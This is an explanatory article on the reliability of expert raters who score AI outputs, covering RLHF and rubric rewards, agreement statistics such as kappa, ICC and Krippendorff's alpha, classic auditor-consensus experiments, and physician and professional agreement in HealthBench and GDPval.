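# How reliable are professional experts as raters for training AI?

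## How expert ratings train AI and how their reliability is measured

AI developers pay accountants, doctors, lawyers and other qualified professionals to score, rank or correct the output of language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These professionals, called expert raters, judge outputs in their own field. An accountant may read two answers to the same tax question and pick the better one, score a single answer from 1 to 5, or check it against a list of points that a good answer should contain. Developers use these judgments both to train models and to test them.

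A program can check a sum but can't settle whether a memo on a company's payroll controls is sound, so a professional's judgment becomes the standard for the memo, and any flaws in that judgment pass into the training data. How good the standard is depends on whether two professionals give the same verdict on the same memo, whether one of them would give it again a month later, and whether the verdict is right. Accounting researchers began testing auditors' judgments in these ways in the 1970s, long before anyone used such judgments to train AI.

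### From a professional's verdict to a trained model

The standard method for training AI on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal, 2025) divides it into three stages: collecting the feedback, training a reward model to predict it, and using those predictions to optimise the main model.

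In the first stage the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The reward model, which the second stage produces, is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual formula turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

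When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers either one at 50%. If one response leads by one point, the probability that the rater prefers it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

In the third stage, the main model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the batch's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the results are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, so the first two answers become less likely and the last two more likely. No professional reads these answers, but a few thousand human judgments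 can influence a very large number of automatic scores through the reward model.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others replace it with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, that a language model uses to score each answer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data. A specialist writes 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, grades a sample answer by hand, and checks that the language model grader reaches the same verdict on each criterion. The specialist then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and confirms that the grader's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the specialist had to spell out what poetic alliteration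 is. The reward is the fraction of criteria that an answer meets. After training on about 900 such prompts, a small model met 73.4% of criteria on prompts it had not seen, up from 57.9%. That figure comes from a single training run by a firm with an interest in the result.

Rubrics also help when expert time is scarce. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment firm Vanguard trained a model to rephrase users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded only about 100 rephrasings on a scale of 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, giving the most weight (0.35) to preserving what the user wanted to know. Before training, they checked an AI grader's scores against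 the experts' grades.

One argument for a rubric is that a pass-or-fail reward often fails to distinguish between answers. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing, all eight answers in a batch will get the same mark 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that batch. Finer scores fix this, but they were not enough to improve the search results. With a finely graded reward based on search results alone, the right document was among the top three for 71.9% of questions, the same as with no rephrasing. Adding the experts' rubric raised this to 74.0%. The gain is small, the questions covered general knowledge rather than finance, and the check on the grader reused the sample the rubric came from. Still, the comparison isolates the experts' contribution better than most.

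The last use of expert ratings is to check AI graders. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes 60,896 grades that physicians gave to 29,511 responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeats the original check on a sample of these and finds that GPT-4.1 as grader has a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the original 0.709. (Macro-F1 scores the match separately for "criterion met" and "criterion not met" and averages the two; 1 is a perfect match.) Whether 0.71 is good depends on how well a second physician would have done. On the part of HealthBench that overlaps with its Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) puts AI graders at 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians' agreement with one another at 0.728. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a grader trained on physicians' own scores and compares it with the agreement between physicians.

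### Why professionals, and how many

Early RLHF relied heavily on crowd workers, who label data online for small sums and have no special training. This works for everyday tasks. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for jobs such as sorting texts by sentiment, while legal text often needs specialists who can apply its concepts and resolve its ambiguities. As models took on professional work, crowd workers could no longer tell a good answer from a plausible one. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional-level tasks, uses rubrics written by people with doctorates in chemistry or physics, or with MBAs or equivalent experience in consulting or finance.

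The market for expert raters has grown fast. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert raters, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in its network. A Chinese-language report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays figures from the news site The Information that put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. The contractors' share is about $410 million, or about $80 each for six months if divided among five million people. This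 suggests that most of the network does little or no paid work, so the money is a better guide to scale than the number of experts.

Firms outside the AI industry now also pay for experts' work. The information company Thomson Reuters built its own model for legal, tax and journalistic work, and *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists payments to domain experts as part of the development cost of about $40 million. The company focused the experts' work on subjects where it had little existing training data.

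### Four things that reliability can mean

Suppose a developer wants a model to judge internal control, a company's procedures for preventing and catching errors and fraud in its accounts. The developer pays auditors to read descriptions of 40 payroll departments and label each department reliable or unreliable. Each description contains several cues, which are single pieces of information that can inform a judgment, such as whether the clerk who adds employees to the payroll also pays them or whether a manager reviews overtime. Two months later, the auditors label the same 40 departments again. Investigators then establish which departments had let errors through.

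Consensus is how much different auditors agree about the same departments. Consistency is how closely one auditor's two rounds of labels agree; other writers call it stability or test-retest reliability. Accuracy is how closely the labels match what the investigators found. Self-insight is how closely the weights an auditor claims to give the cues match the weights inferred from the auditor's labels. To measure it, a researcher asks the auditor to divide 100 points among the cues, fits a statistical model that predicts the auditor's labels from the cues, and compares the model's weights with the auditor's points.

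An auditor can have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, if a payroll scandal makes all the auditors stricter between the two rounds, they can agree with one another in both rounds even though their own ratings have changed. They can also agree and all be wrong, if they all focused on who pays the staff when the errors came from overtime. Despite that shared focus, each may sincerely claim to have weighed every cue equally.

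Suppose an auditor passes every department with more than ten employees but believes she is judging them on separation of duties. She will repeat her labels exactly, so they will be consistent. But they won't reliably match the labels of her colleagues, who use other rules, and they won't identify which departments have errors, because size has no bearing on the errors. Her explanation of her labels will also be wrong.

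Accuracy is a little different, because perfectly accurate auditors would also be consistent and agree with each other. The relationship is weaker when accuracy is less than perfect. An auditor who labels 32 of the 40 departments correctly in both rounds, but misses a different eight each time, has changed his label for 16 of them. Less accurate colleagues will often disagree with him, and he may be wrong about which cue led him to the right answers.

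A rater can also have self-insight without being consistent, accurate or in agreement with other raters. Suppose an auditor says he gives separation of duties twice as much weight as the review of overtime, and the statistical model shows the same ratio. If he works hastily, his labels will still vary widely around his own rule, and the rule may be a bad one that nobody else follows.

Consensus is the easiest of the four to measure, since it takes only a second rater, and it is the one AI developers usually report, when they report any. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. To measure consistency, developers have to show the same rater the same case twice. Measuring accuracy requires a known outcome, and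 developers often hire experts because there isn't one.

### Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree often by luck. Suppose two accountants each accept or reject 100 AI-written answers:

| | Second accountant accepts | Second accountant rejects | Total |
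|---|---|---|---|
| First accountant accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| First accountant rejects | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, or 85%. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first accountant accepts 87% of answers and the second 88%. If each accepted answers at random at those rates, both would accept 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.6% of the time and both would reject 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.1%, and kappa is (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

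The drop from 85% to 0.31 reflects real disagreement about which answers to reject. Of the 20 answers that at least one accountant rejected, both rejected only 5. This matters to a developer who wants the raters to catch bad answers, because the two rarely rejected the same ones.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree most of the time, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate AI-written extracts from Italian tax-court rulings on a scale of 1 to 5. On the form of the summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Almost every rating was a 4 or a 5, so the agreement expected by chance was already high, and a few one-point differences were enough to push kappa below zero. On another item, both annotators gave every extract a 5, which makes kappa undefined because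 the formula then divides zero by zero.

Some of them prefer other corrections. One, PABAK, sets chance agreement for yes-or-no verdicts at 50% and would give the two accountants 0.70. Another, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement in a way that keeps it low when one verdict is much more common, and would give them 0.81. The dispute remains open. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports both the advice to use AC1 when kappa becomes unstable and the objection that AC1 measures something different rather than correcting kappa. For catching bad answers, kappa's lower figure seems more useful here, as long as the developer also sees the table.

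### Agreement on scores

When raters give scores, the simplest summary of their agreement is the mean pairwise correlation, which is the average of the correlations between every pair of raters. It shows whether raters put the answers in a similar order with similar spacing, but not whether they give the same scores. If one accountant scores five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the second accountant scores every answer two points lower.

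The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. In its usual form for absolute agreement,

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover error)

For the two accountants, that is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2 + 0), or 0.56. A second form leaves out the variance between raters, on the assumption that a uniformly harsh rater does no harm. It gives 2.5 / (2.5 + 0), or 1. A constant two-point gap is harmless for a reward model that learns only which answer is better. But a developer who discards every answer that scores below 5 would discard three of the five using the second accountant's scores and one using the first's.

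The ICC also comes in one version for a single rater and another for the average of several. Averaging k raters whose single-rater ICC is r gives

ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists scored AI responses to mental-health prompts. The pooled reliability was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of all three. By the same formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75. The formula assumes that raters' differences behave like random error and cancel out in the average, which is disputed.

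Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these measures. It handles any number of raters, gaps in the data, and categories as well as scores:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

When two raters sort cases into categories, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, although James treats them as equivalent. They differ because alpha pools both raters' verdicts before calculating chance agreement. For the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.318 and kappa is 0.314. When raters give scores, differences in harshness lower alpha more than they lower the ICC. For the two accountants with the constant gap, alpha is 0.40 and the ICC is 0.56. With larger gaps, the two measures can have opposite signs. On one of the psychiatrists' rating scales, the ICC was 0.087 and alpha was −0.203.

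All of these formulas can also measure consistency, by comparing one person's first and second rounds, and accuracy, by comparing a rater's answers with the correct ones. Alsagheer and colleagues measured both for ten people who judged AI answers to reasoning questions. Those who had done well on a rationality test kept 92% of their verdicts in a second round and erred on 8% of answers when checked against the correct labels. The others kept 45% and erred on 34%. The study provides little evidence about experts, because it had only ten raters and none were chosen for their profession. In addition, a single doctoral student wrote the correct labels. The design is still worth copying because it measures consistency and accuracy separately.

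### Thresholds, and why figures from different studies do not line up

Researchers usually describe these numbers in words. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues follow Cicchetti, who called values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or above excellent. Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67, and researchers usually consider 0.80 or above good.

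These cut-offs have no mathematical basis. When three financial analysts checked research reports against rubrics for *FinResearchBench II* (2026), their mean kappa was 0.622. That is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale and good on Cicchetti's, but it would fall short of Krippendorff's minimum. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, calls what counts as a good kappa "fairly arbitrary" and reports recommended cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.8. It recommends the higher ones only for work in which definitions leave no room for judgment and mistakes have serious consequences. Mistakes in rating professional work often have serious consequences, but the definitions usually leave room for judgment.

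Comparing figures across studies is even riskier. The two accountants above agreed on 85% of answers, with a kappa of 0.31. Two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed less often, on 75.6% of criteria, but had a higher kappa of 0.512. Neither pair is simply more reliable, because the accountants accepted nearly everything and would therefore be expected to agree by chance much more often.

Reliability figures depend on the unit being compared as much as on the formula. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between graders who scored financial work with a rubric. That figure isn't directly comparable to the analysts' 0.622, because it is based on total scores, while the analysts' is based on verdicts on single criteria. Two graders can each award 20 points out of 30 and still disagree on 20 of the 30 criteria, because their differences cancel in the total.

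The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the variance between answers is 2.5 and all other variance adds up to 1, the ICC is 0.71. If the same raters judge answers of nearly equal quality, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.33, even though they judge just as carefully. Raters who compare several strong models may therefore look unreliable only because the answers are similar in quality.

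Even within one study, the choice of measure can change the ranking. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several AI graders marked the same answers to 101 tasks. The best AI grader scored slightly higher than a second expert on kappa (0.605 to 0.589) but slightly lower on macro-F1 (0.802 to 0.813). Gaps that small may be only sampling error, which is why James asks researchers to publish a confidence interval with every coefficient. The 95% interval around the two accountants' kappa of 0.31 on 100 answers runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.58.

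## The case that professionals agree well enough to set the standard

The level of agreement raters need depends on what the ratings are for. A developer who trains a model to write audit memos wants memos that a competent auditor would accept. The most favourable view of expert raters is that auditors already share a working idea of what is acceptable, and that their remaining disagreement is no worse than what their clients already tolerate. The evidence for this view begins with the auditing experiments of the 1970s.

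### Why agreement became the measure of quality

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that professionals must meet several conditions before they count as experts. Haron (1996), in *Internal and External Auditors*, names two of them: experts must agree with each other about the same cases, and each must be consistent over time. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because a whole profession can share a mistake. Joyce (1976), in *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning*, argued that if auditing has a common core of knowledge, and if education, certification and training pass it on, different auditors should judge the same situation alike. On this reasoning, disagreement is evidence against the training or against the existence of a common core.

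Einhorn also distinguished agreement in principle from agreement in fact. *Assessing Control Risk* (Morton and Felix, 1990) applies the distinction to control risk, the risk that a company's internal controls will miss a serious error. Auditors agree in principle when they share an understanding of what evidence to collect, how to weigh and combine it, and how the result should affect the audit. They agree in fact when they give the same company the same rating. Professional standards are meant to produce agreement in principle, which should lead to more agreement on ratings.

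Experts can still give the same rating for different reasons. Morton and Felix describe two companies whose control risk an auditor sets at the maximum. One has weak controls. The other has controls that look strong but would cost too much to test, and the auditing standard then in force also allowed the maximum rating for that reason. The first company needs a search for errors, but the second may not. A developer who collected only the ratings could not tell the two companies apart.

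Auditing researchers made agreement their usual measure of quality, even though it guarantees so little, because they had few alternatives. Morton and Felix point out that nobody generally knows the correct decision at each stage of an audit, and that a wrong one is often discovered only after the audit has failed, if ever. For example, an auditor who trusts weak controls at a company where nobody steals anything will not learn of the mistake.

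Courts have the same difficulty and turn to the auditor's peers. Haron quotes a 1971 auditing textbook by Willingham and Carmichael, which defines the care an auditor owes a client as the care other auditors would ordinarily take in similar circumstances. Auditors who defend a decision in court often call expert witnesses to establish that it was prudent.

This legal standard provides the best argument for letting professionals set the standard for AI. Whether an auditor took enough care in choosing how many invoices to check depends on what prudent auditors would have done. When a panel of auditors agrees on such a question, their agreement is therefore a large part of what makes the answer right. The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers don't depend on professional opinion, such as whether an account contains an error. Even on questions of prudence, it holds only if auditors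 do agree.

### Ashton's payroll experiment

Ashton (1974) tested this in a controlled experiment, which *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* and *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk* (Haron and Buckless, 1989) both describe in detail. Ashton recruited 63 auditors from two national firms, one regional firm and one local firm in the Minneapolis and St Paul area. Most had two or three years of experience. Each auditor read a description of a company and a checklist of six questions about its payroll controls, already answered "yes" or "no". Two of the questions concerned separation of duties, which means dividing a task among employees so that no one person can both commit a fraud and conceal it. The auditor rated the payroll system on a six-point scale from "extremely weak" to "adequate to strong", then did the same for 31 more checklists with different answers.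 The task took 30 to 40 minutes, or about a minute per case.

Six yes-or-no questions allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of answers. Ashton used 32 of them, chosen so that each question had a "yes" in 16 cases and a "no" in the other 16, and the answers to any two questions were uncorrelated. This let him calculate how much of the variation in an auditor's ratings came from each question.

The mean pairwise correlation among the 63 auditors was 0.70. That is close to the most one could expect, since the auditors' ratings correlated at only 0.81 with their own ratings in a later round. On average, they agreed with auditors at other firms as closely as with colleagues at their own.

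The two questions on separation of duties explained 51.4% of the variance in ratings. All six questions, taken one at a time, explained just over 80%, and combinations of two questions added only 6.4%, so the auditors were mostly adding up answers rather than looking for patterns among them. Their priorities still differed a good deal, as each of the six questions carried the most weight for at least one auditor and the least for at least one other.

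It is possible to see how people with such different priorities could agree at 0.70. In a balanced design, and provided both auditors prefer a "yes" to a "no", each question adds a fixed amount to the correlation between them:

contribution of a question = √(its share of the first auditor's variance × its share of the second's)

Suppose each of the two separation-of-duties questions accounts for 25% of the variance in both auditors' ratings. One further question accounts for another 30% of the variance in each auditor's ratings, and the remaining 20% is unrelated noise. If the further question is the same for both auditors, the correlation between their ratings is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.80. If it is different for each, the correlation is still 0.50, even though the auditors agree only about separation of duties.

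The auditors agreed about the control that most of them considered decisive, which supporters of expert raters can count in their favor. But it also means that much of their agreement comes from a single principle that every auditing textbook teaches. When Ashton and Kramer repeated the study in 1980 with 30 auditing students, the students' mean correlation was 0.66.

### Replications with other auditors and other accounts

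A larger version of the task produced a similar result. *Descriptive Modeling of Auditors Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton and Brown, 1980) used eight questions instead of six and asked for 160 ratings, 32 of them repeats. The 31 auditors worked for large firms in Chicago, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and nearly all had between one and three years of experience. The mean correlation was 0.67, and separation of duties explained 50.9% of the variance, almost exactly what Ashton had found.

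Hamilton and Wright's 1982 study, which Buckless summarises, included 78 auditors with a much wider range of experience. The mean correlation ranged from 0.69 at one firm to 0.77 at another. These are slightly higher than Ashton's figures, but the study used a different checklist that should produce higher correlations even if the auditors are no more alike. Hamilton and Wright dropped two of the original questions and split the two on separation of duties into three, so three of the five questions concerned the principle on which auditors already agreed. Separation of duties then explained 75.4% of the variance.

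The finding also held outside payroll. Haron describes a 1983 experiment in which Eggleton and Choo asked 60 auditors in New Zealand to rate controls over five areas, including inventories, investments and cash payments. Consensus was similar to the level in earlier studies. Tabor found a similar level that same year among 109 auditors from the largest firms who judged controls over sales. There were eventually enough studies for Trotman and Wood (1991) to combine the results statistically in *A Metaanalysis of Studies on Internal Control Judgments*.

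These experiments give solid support to one part of the favourable view, that auditors who receive the same short list of facts about each company's controls will rank the companies in roughly the same order. A correlation can't show whether they would set the same threshold for what is acceptable.

### Agreeing about the controls but not about the work

Auditors rate a company's controls to decide how much checking to do, and Joyce tested that decision. He gave 35 auditors from four large national firms a set of cases much like Ashton's, except that the controls concerned accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company. Each auditor wrote down how many hours to spend on each of five audit procedures, instead of rating the controls. Joyce added up each auditor's hours for each case and correlated the totals of every pair of auditors over the first 16 cases.

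The mean correlation was 0.37, about half of Ashton's. Individual pairs ranged from −0.69 to 0.94, and a negative correlation means that one auditor tended to add hours in the cases where the other cut them. Each pair's correlation comes from only 16 cases, so chance would produce some spread, but not this much. If every pair's true correlation were 0.37, only one pair in a thousand would fall below about −0.44, and one in a thousand above about 0.85. Joyce's 35 auditors make only 595 pairs. Some pairs therefore shared an approach to planning, while others took opposing approaches.

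Joyce concluded that auditors could agree on the quality of a company's controls and still disagree about how that should affect their work. A planning formula that Buckless sets out, from the American auditing standards of the early 1980s, shows how this can happen:

risk allowed in detailed tests = overall risk allowed / (risk of an uncaught error × risk that analytical review misses it)

The risk of an uncaught error is the chance that a serious error gets into the accounts and past the company's controls. In analytical review, the auditor looks for odd patterns in the figures, such as sales that rise while deliveries fall. In detailed tests, the auditor checks individual transactions and balances, and must do more of these tests to allow less risk in them.

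Suppose two auditors both want an overall risk of 5% and agree exactly about the controls at four companies. The first believes that analytical review misses only 10% of errors. The second doesn't rely on it at all, which puts the risk of a miss at 100%. The formula then gives these allowed risks, with anything over 100% cut to 100%:

| Risk of an uncaught error (both auditors agree) | Allowed risk, first auditor | Allowed risk, second auditor |
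|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |

The first auditor treats three of the four companies alike and does little detailed testing at any of them, while the second does more at each step. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.54, even though the auditors agree completely about the controls. Real auditors don't follow the formula closely. Buckless found that audit managers added the risks in their heads rather than multiplying them. But the example shows that a plan depends on several judgments, and that disagreement over any one of them can hide agreement on the rest.

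Differences in audit method could explain the negative correlations. Haron suggests that the hours Joyce's auditors planned partly reflected their firms' audit approaches. Morton and Felix note that an auditor can gather enough evidence by testing the controls heavily and checking few balances, or by doing the reverse. When controls are strong, one auditor may therefore spend extra hours confirming that they work, while another may save hours by relying on them.

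Mock and Turner (1981), in *Internal Accounting Control Evaluation and Auditor Judgment*, found in an experiment that when auditors received better results from tests of a company's controls, they relied on the controls more and cut back their other tests, as the standards intend. But the sample sizes they recommended varied widely, and so did their reasons. They differed on what a given test was for, which strengths in the controls were relevant to it, and how far they were willing to rely on those strengths. Mock and Turner also cite a 1977 experiment by Ronald Weber, who gave auditors a computer simulation to help them judge a system's errors. The auditors perceived the errors more accurately but did not significantly change their audit plans.

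Joyce's figure is probably at the low end. In *Auditor Consensus in Internal Control Evaluation and Audit Program-Planning* (1982), Gaumnitz, Nunamaker and colleagues had the same auditors rate the controls and plan the hours. These auditors agreed on the ratings as much as Ashton's did, and agreed on the hours more than Joyce's did. Gaumnitz and colleagues thought that writing down a rating first had reminded the auditors to plan less work where controls were strong. Kaplan tested that explanation in 1985 by comparing auditors who gave a rating first with auditors who only planned, and found no difference in consensus. Agreement on hours among his auditors fell between the levels Joyce and Gaumnitz had found.

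Both kinds of judgment arise when auditors rate AI work. If a model assesses a company's controls, Ashton's result is the closer guide to how far raters will agree. If it writes an audit plan, each rater will tend to compare it with the plan he or she would have written. Even then, Joyce's 0.37 understates how far they will agree, because an auditor can accept a plan he or she would not have chosen, and Joyce did not ask auditors whether the others' hours were reasonable.

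### Whether simple cases inflate agreement

The payroll experiments left out much of what makes auditing hard. An auditor at a real company has to find out who does what, notice which facts matter and decide whether to believe the staff. Ashton's auditors received six reliable answers on one sheet. The cases also ranged from companies with nearly all the controls in place to companies with nearly all of them missing, and it is easy to agree that the first kind is better.

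In 1979 Reckers and Taylor ran a study that was closer to practice. According to Haron, they described five companies using an audit firm's 36-question questionnaire. Thirty auditors with an average of seven and a half years of experience rated the reliability of each company's controls from 0 to 100%, which took an hour or more. The mean correlation was about 0.155, less than a quarter of Ashton's.

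Part of that drop comes from the similarity of the companies rather than the longer questionnaire. None of the five was an extreme case, and correlations shrink when the things rated are alike. A correlation of 0.70 implies that real differences between cases produce 2.33 times as much variance as the auditors' disagreements do. If the auditors disagreed no more than before, a correlation of 0.155 would require that ratio to fall to 0.18, which means the variance from real differences would have to be about thirteen times smaller. Five middling companies may well resemble one another far more than Ashton's 32 payroll systems did, but a thirteenfold difference is large, so it seems likely that the extra questions also gave the auditors more to disagree about.

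Later work on computer systems points the same way. Haron reports that Landry (1989) found very low consensus among 85 internal and external auditors evaluating computer controls, and that Moffeit (1985) found a lack of consensus among 90 auditors judging a computerised payroll. By contrast, *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* reports a high degree of consensus in a deliberately simple computerised setting, which fits the suspicion that simplicity helps. But separation of duties did not explain most of the variance in that study, so high agreement doesn't always depend on one dominant principle. Lin, Fraser and Hatherly's *Auditor analytical review judgement* (2003) found only moderate consensus among auditors in the United Kingdom on analytical review, which requires them to interpret figures rather than checklists.

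More realistic tasks can raise agreement rather than lower it. Buckless objected to the payroll experiments because the auditors in them had to judge a whole system, whereas in practice auditors work through specific objectives one at a time. He had some audit managers assess the risk for an entire account and others assess it for one audit objective within the account. The managers given the narrower, more realistic question agreed more.

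That result matters for AI training because developers can use a rubric to narrow the question. A professional who checks one answer against one criterion is doing a task much like that of Ashton's auditors, though the payroll experiments may be a poor guide to how auditors judge an unfamiliar company when left to work freely.

### How far professionals agree when they grade AI work

For HealthBench, physicians read a conversation and an AI response, then decided whether the response met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Most combinations of response and criterion had two graders, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them.

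The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would produce agreement on 64.6%, because they found the criterion met 77% of the time. If every case had exactly two graders, kappa would be about 0.36, just short of "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, about the same as between physicians and the AI grader.

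The topic made only a modest difference. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, about whether a response had sought enough context from the user. They disagreed in 25.8% of cases on the criteria about emergency referrals and in 19.2% on those about hedging, or how a response handles uncertainty. There is only a slight sign here of the gap between Ashton's and Joyce's results, which one might expect to reappear for referrals because a referral is a decision about what to do.

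The auditing studies did not address strictness, but in HealthBench, differences in how lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and removing their votes lowered the overall rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. A developer who uses such verdicts to pass or fail responses therefore has little reason to worry about a few harsh graders. Most of the disagreement arises because equally strict physicians can still pass different responses.

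Defenders of expert raters can also note that physicians disagree about as much when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies, and only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells. In field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. These tasks differ too much from HealthBench for a close comparison, but they show that patients already depend on judgments about which physicians disagree this much. It is less clear whether that justifies accepting the same level of disagreement in training data, since a patient can seek a second opinion before treatment, while a model may learn from a single grader's verdict.

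In other tests from 2026, the physicians in JHealthBench-L and the analysts in FinResearchBench II judged single criteria, and their reliability figures were higher than those of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who scored whole responses. One would expect this difference from Buckless's experiment, although the professions, responses and measures also differed.

The broadest test of professional agreement on AI work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and engineering. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience, and the tasks took an average of seven hours to complete. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared finished work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. A comparison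 took more than an hour on average, and the graders had to justify their choices. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. An AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over it.

A percentage of matching preferences and a correlation between ratings look like different things, but a standard formula connects them. If two people's ratings roughly follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the chance that they put any two cases in the same order is

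chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With this formula, it is possible to set GDPval beside the auditing experiments:

| Judgment | Mean correlation | Agreement on which of two is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll controls, six questions (Ashton) | 0.70 | 75% |
| Payroll controls, eight questions (Ashton and Brown) | 0.67 | 73% |
| Professional work, human or AI (Patwardhan and colleagues) | about 0.61 | 71% |
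| Planned audit hours (Joyce) | 0.37 | 62% |
| Controls described by 36 questions (Reckers and Taylor) | 0.155 | 55% |

Only the GDPval percentage comes from observed choices, and the formula ignores ties, which GDPval allowed. Even so, the table shows that professionals who compared long, messy documents agreed almost as well as auditors who compared six-line checklists, and much better than auditors who planned their own work. This is the best single piece of evidence for the favourable view. It suggests that Joyce's low figure came at least partly from asking auditors to produce a decision rather than to judge one.

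Two features of GDPval may have raised the agreement figure. Graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a piece of work, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name. If graders shared a like or dislike of a model's style, they would agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. They also spent far more time on each comparison than would be practical for thousands of training examples, and hurried graders might agree less.

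A panel can be quite dependable when its individual members agree with each other 71% of the time. Suppose each profession has one prevailing view of which piece of work is better, and each expert independently sides with it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. The majority of a panel of three, the number of graders GDPval used for each piece of AI work, would side with the prevailing view about 92% of the time. By the same reasoning, the AI grader would side with it about 75% of the time, so it would trail a human expert by about seven points, rather than the five-point difference in agreement rates.

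The calculation depends on the assumptions that the profession has one prevailing view, that experts depart from it independently, and that all comparisons are equally hard. If a profession has two schools that prefer different work, 71% agreement could mean that each expert applies their own school's standard quite faithfully. A larger panel would then show which school has more members, but the developer would still have to decide whether the model should follow the majority.

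## The case that expert disagreement is mostly error that can be reduced

Two auditors who share the same approach can still rate the same company differently. One may be stricter with every client, or may have read the file at the end of a long day. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that much professional disagreement is noise of this kind, meaning unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical, and that organisations badly underestimate it. At one insurance company, underwriters priced the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical gap was 55%.

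This view implies that a developer should treat most differences between expert raters as error and try to remove them before training the model on their ratings.

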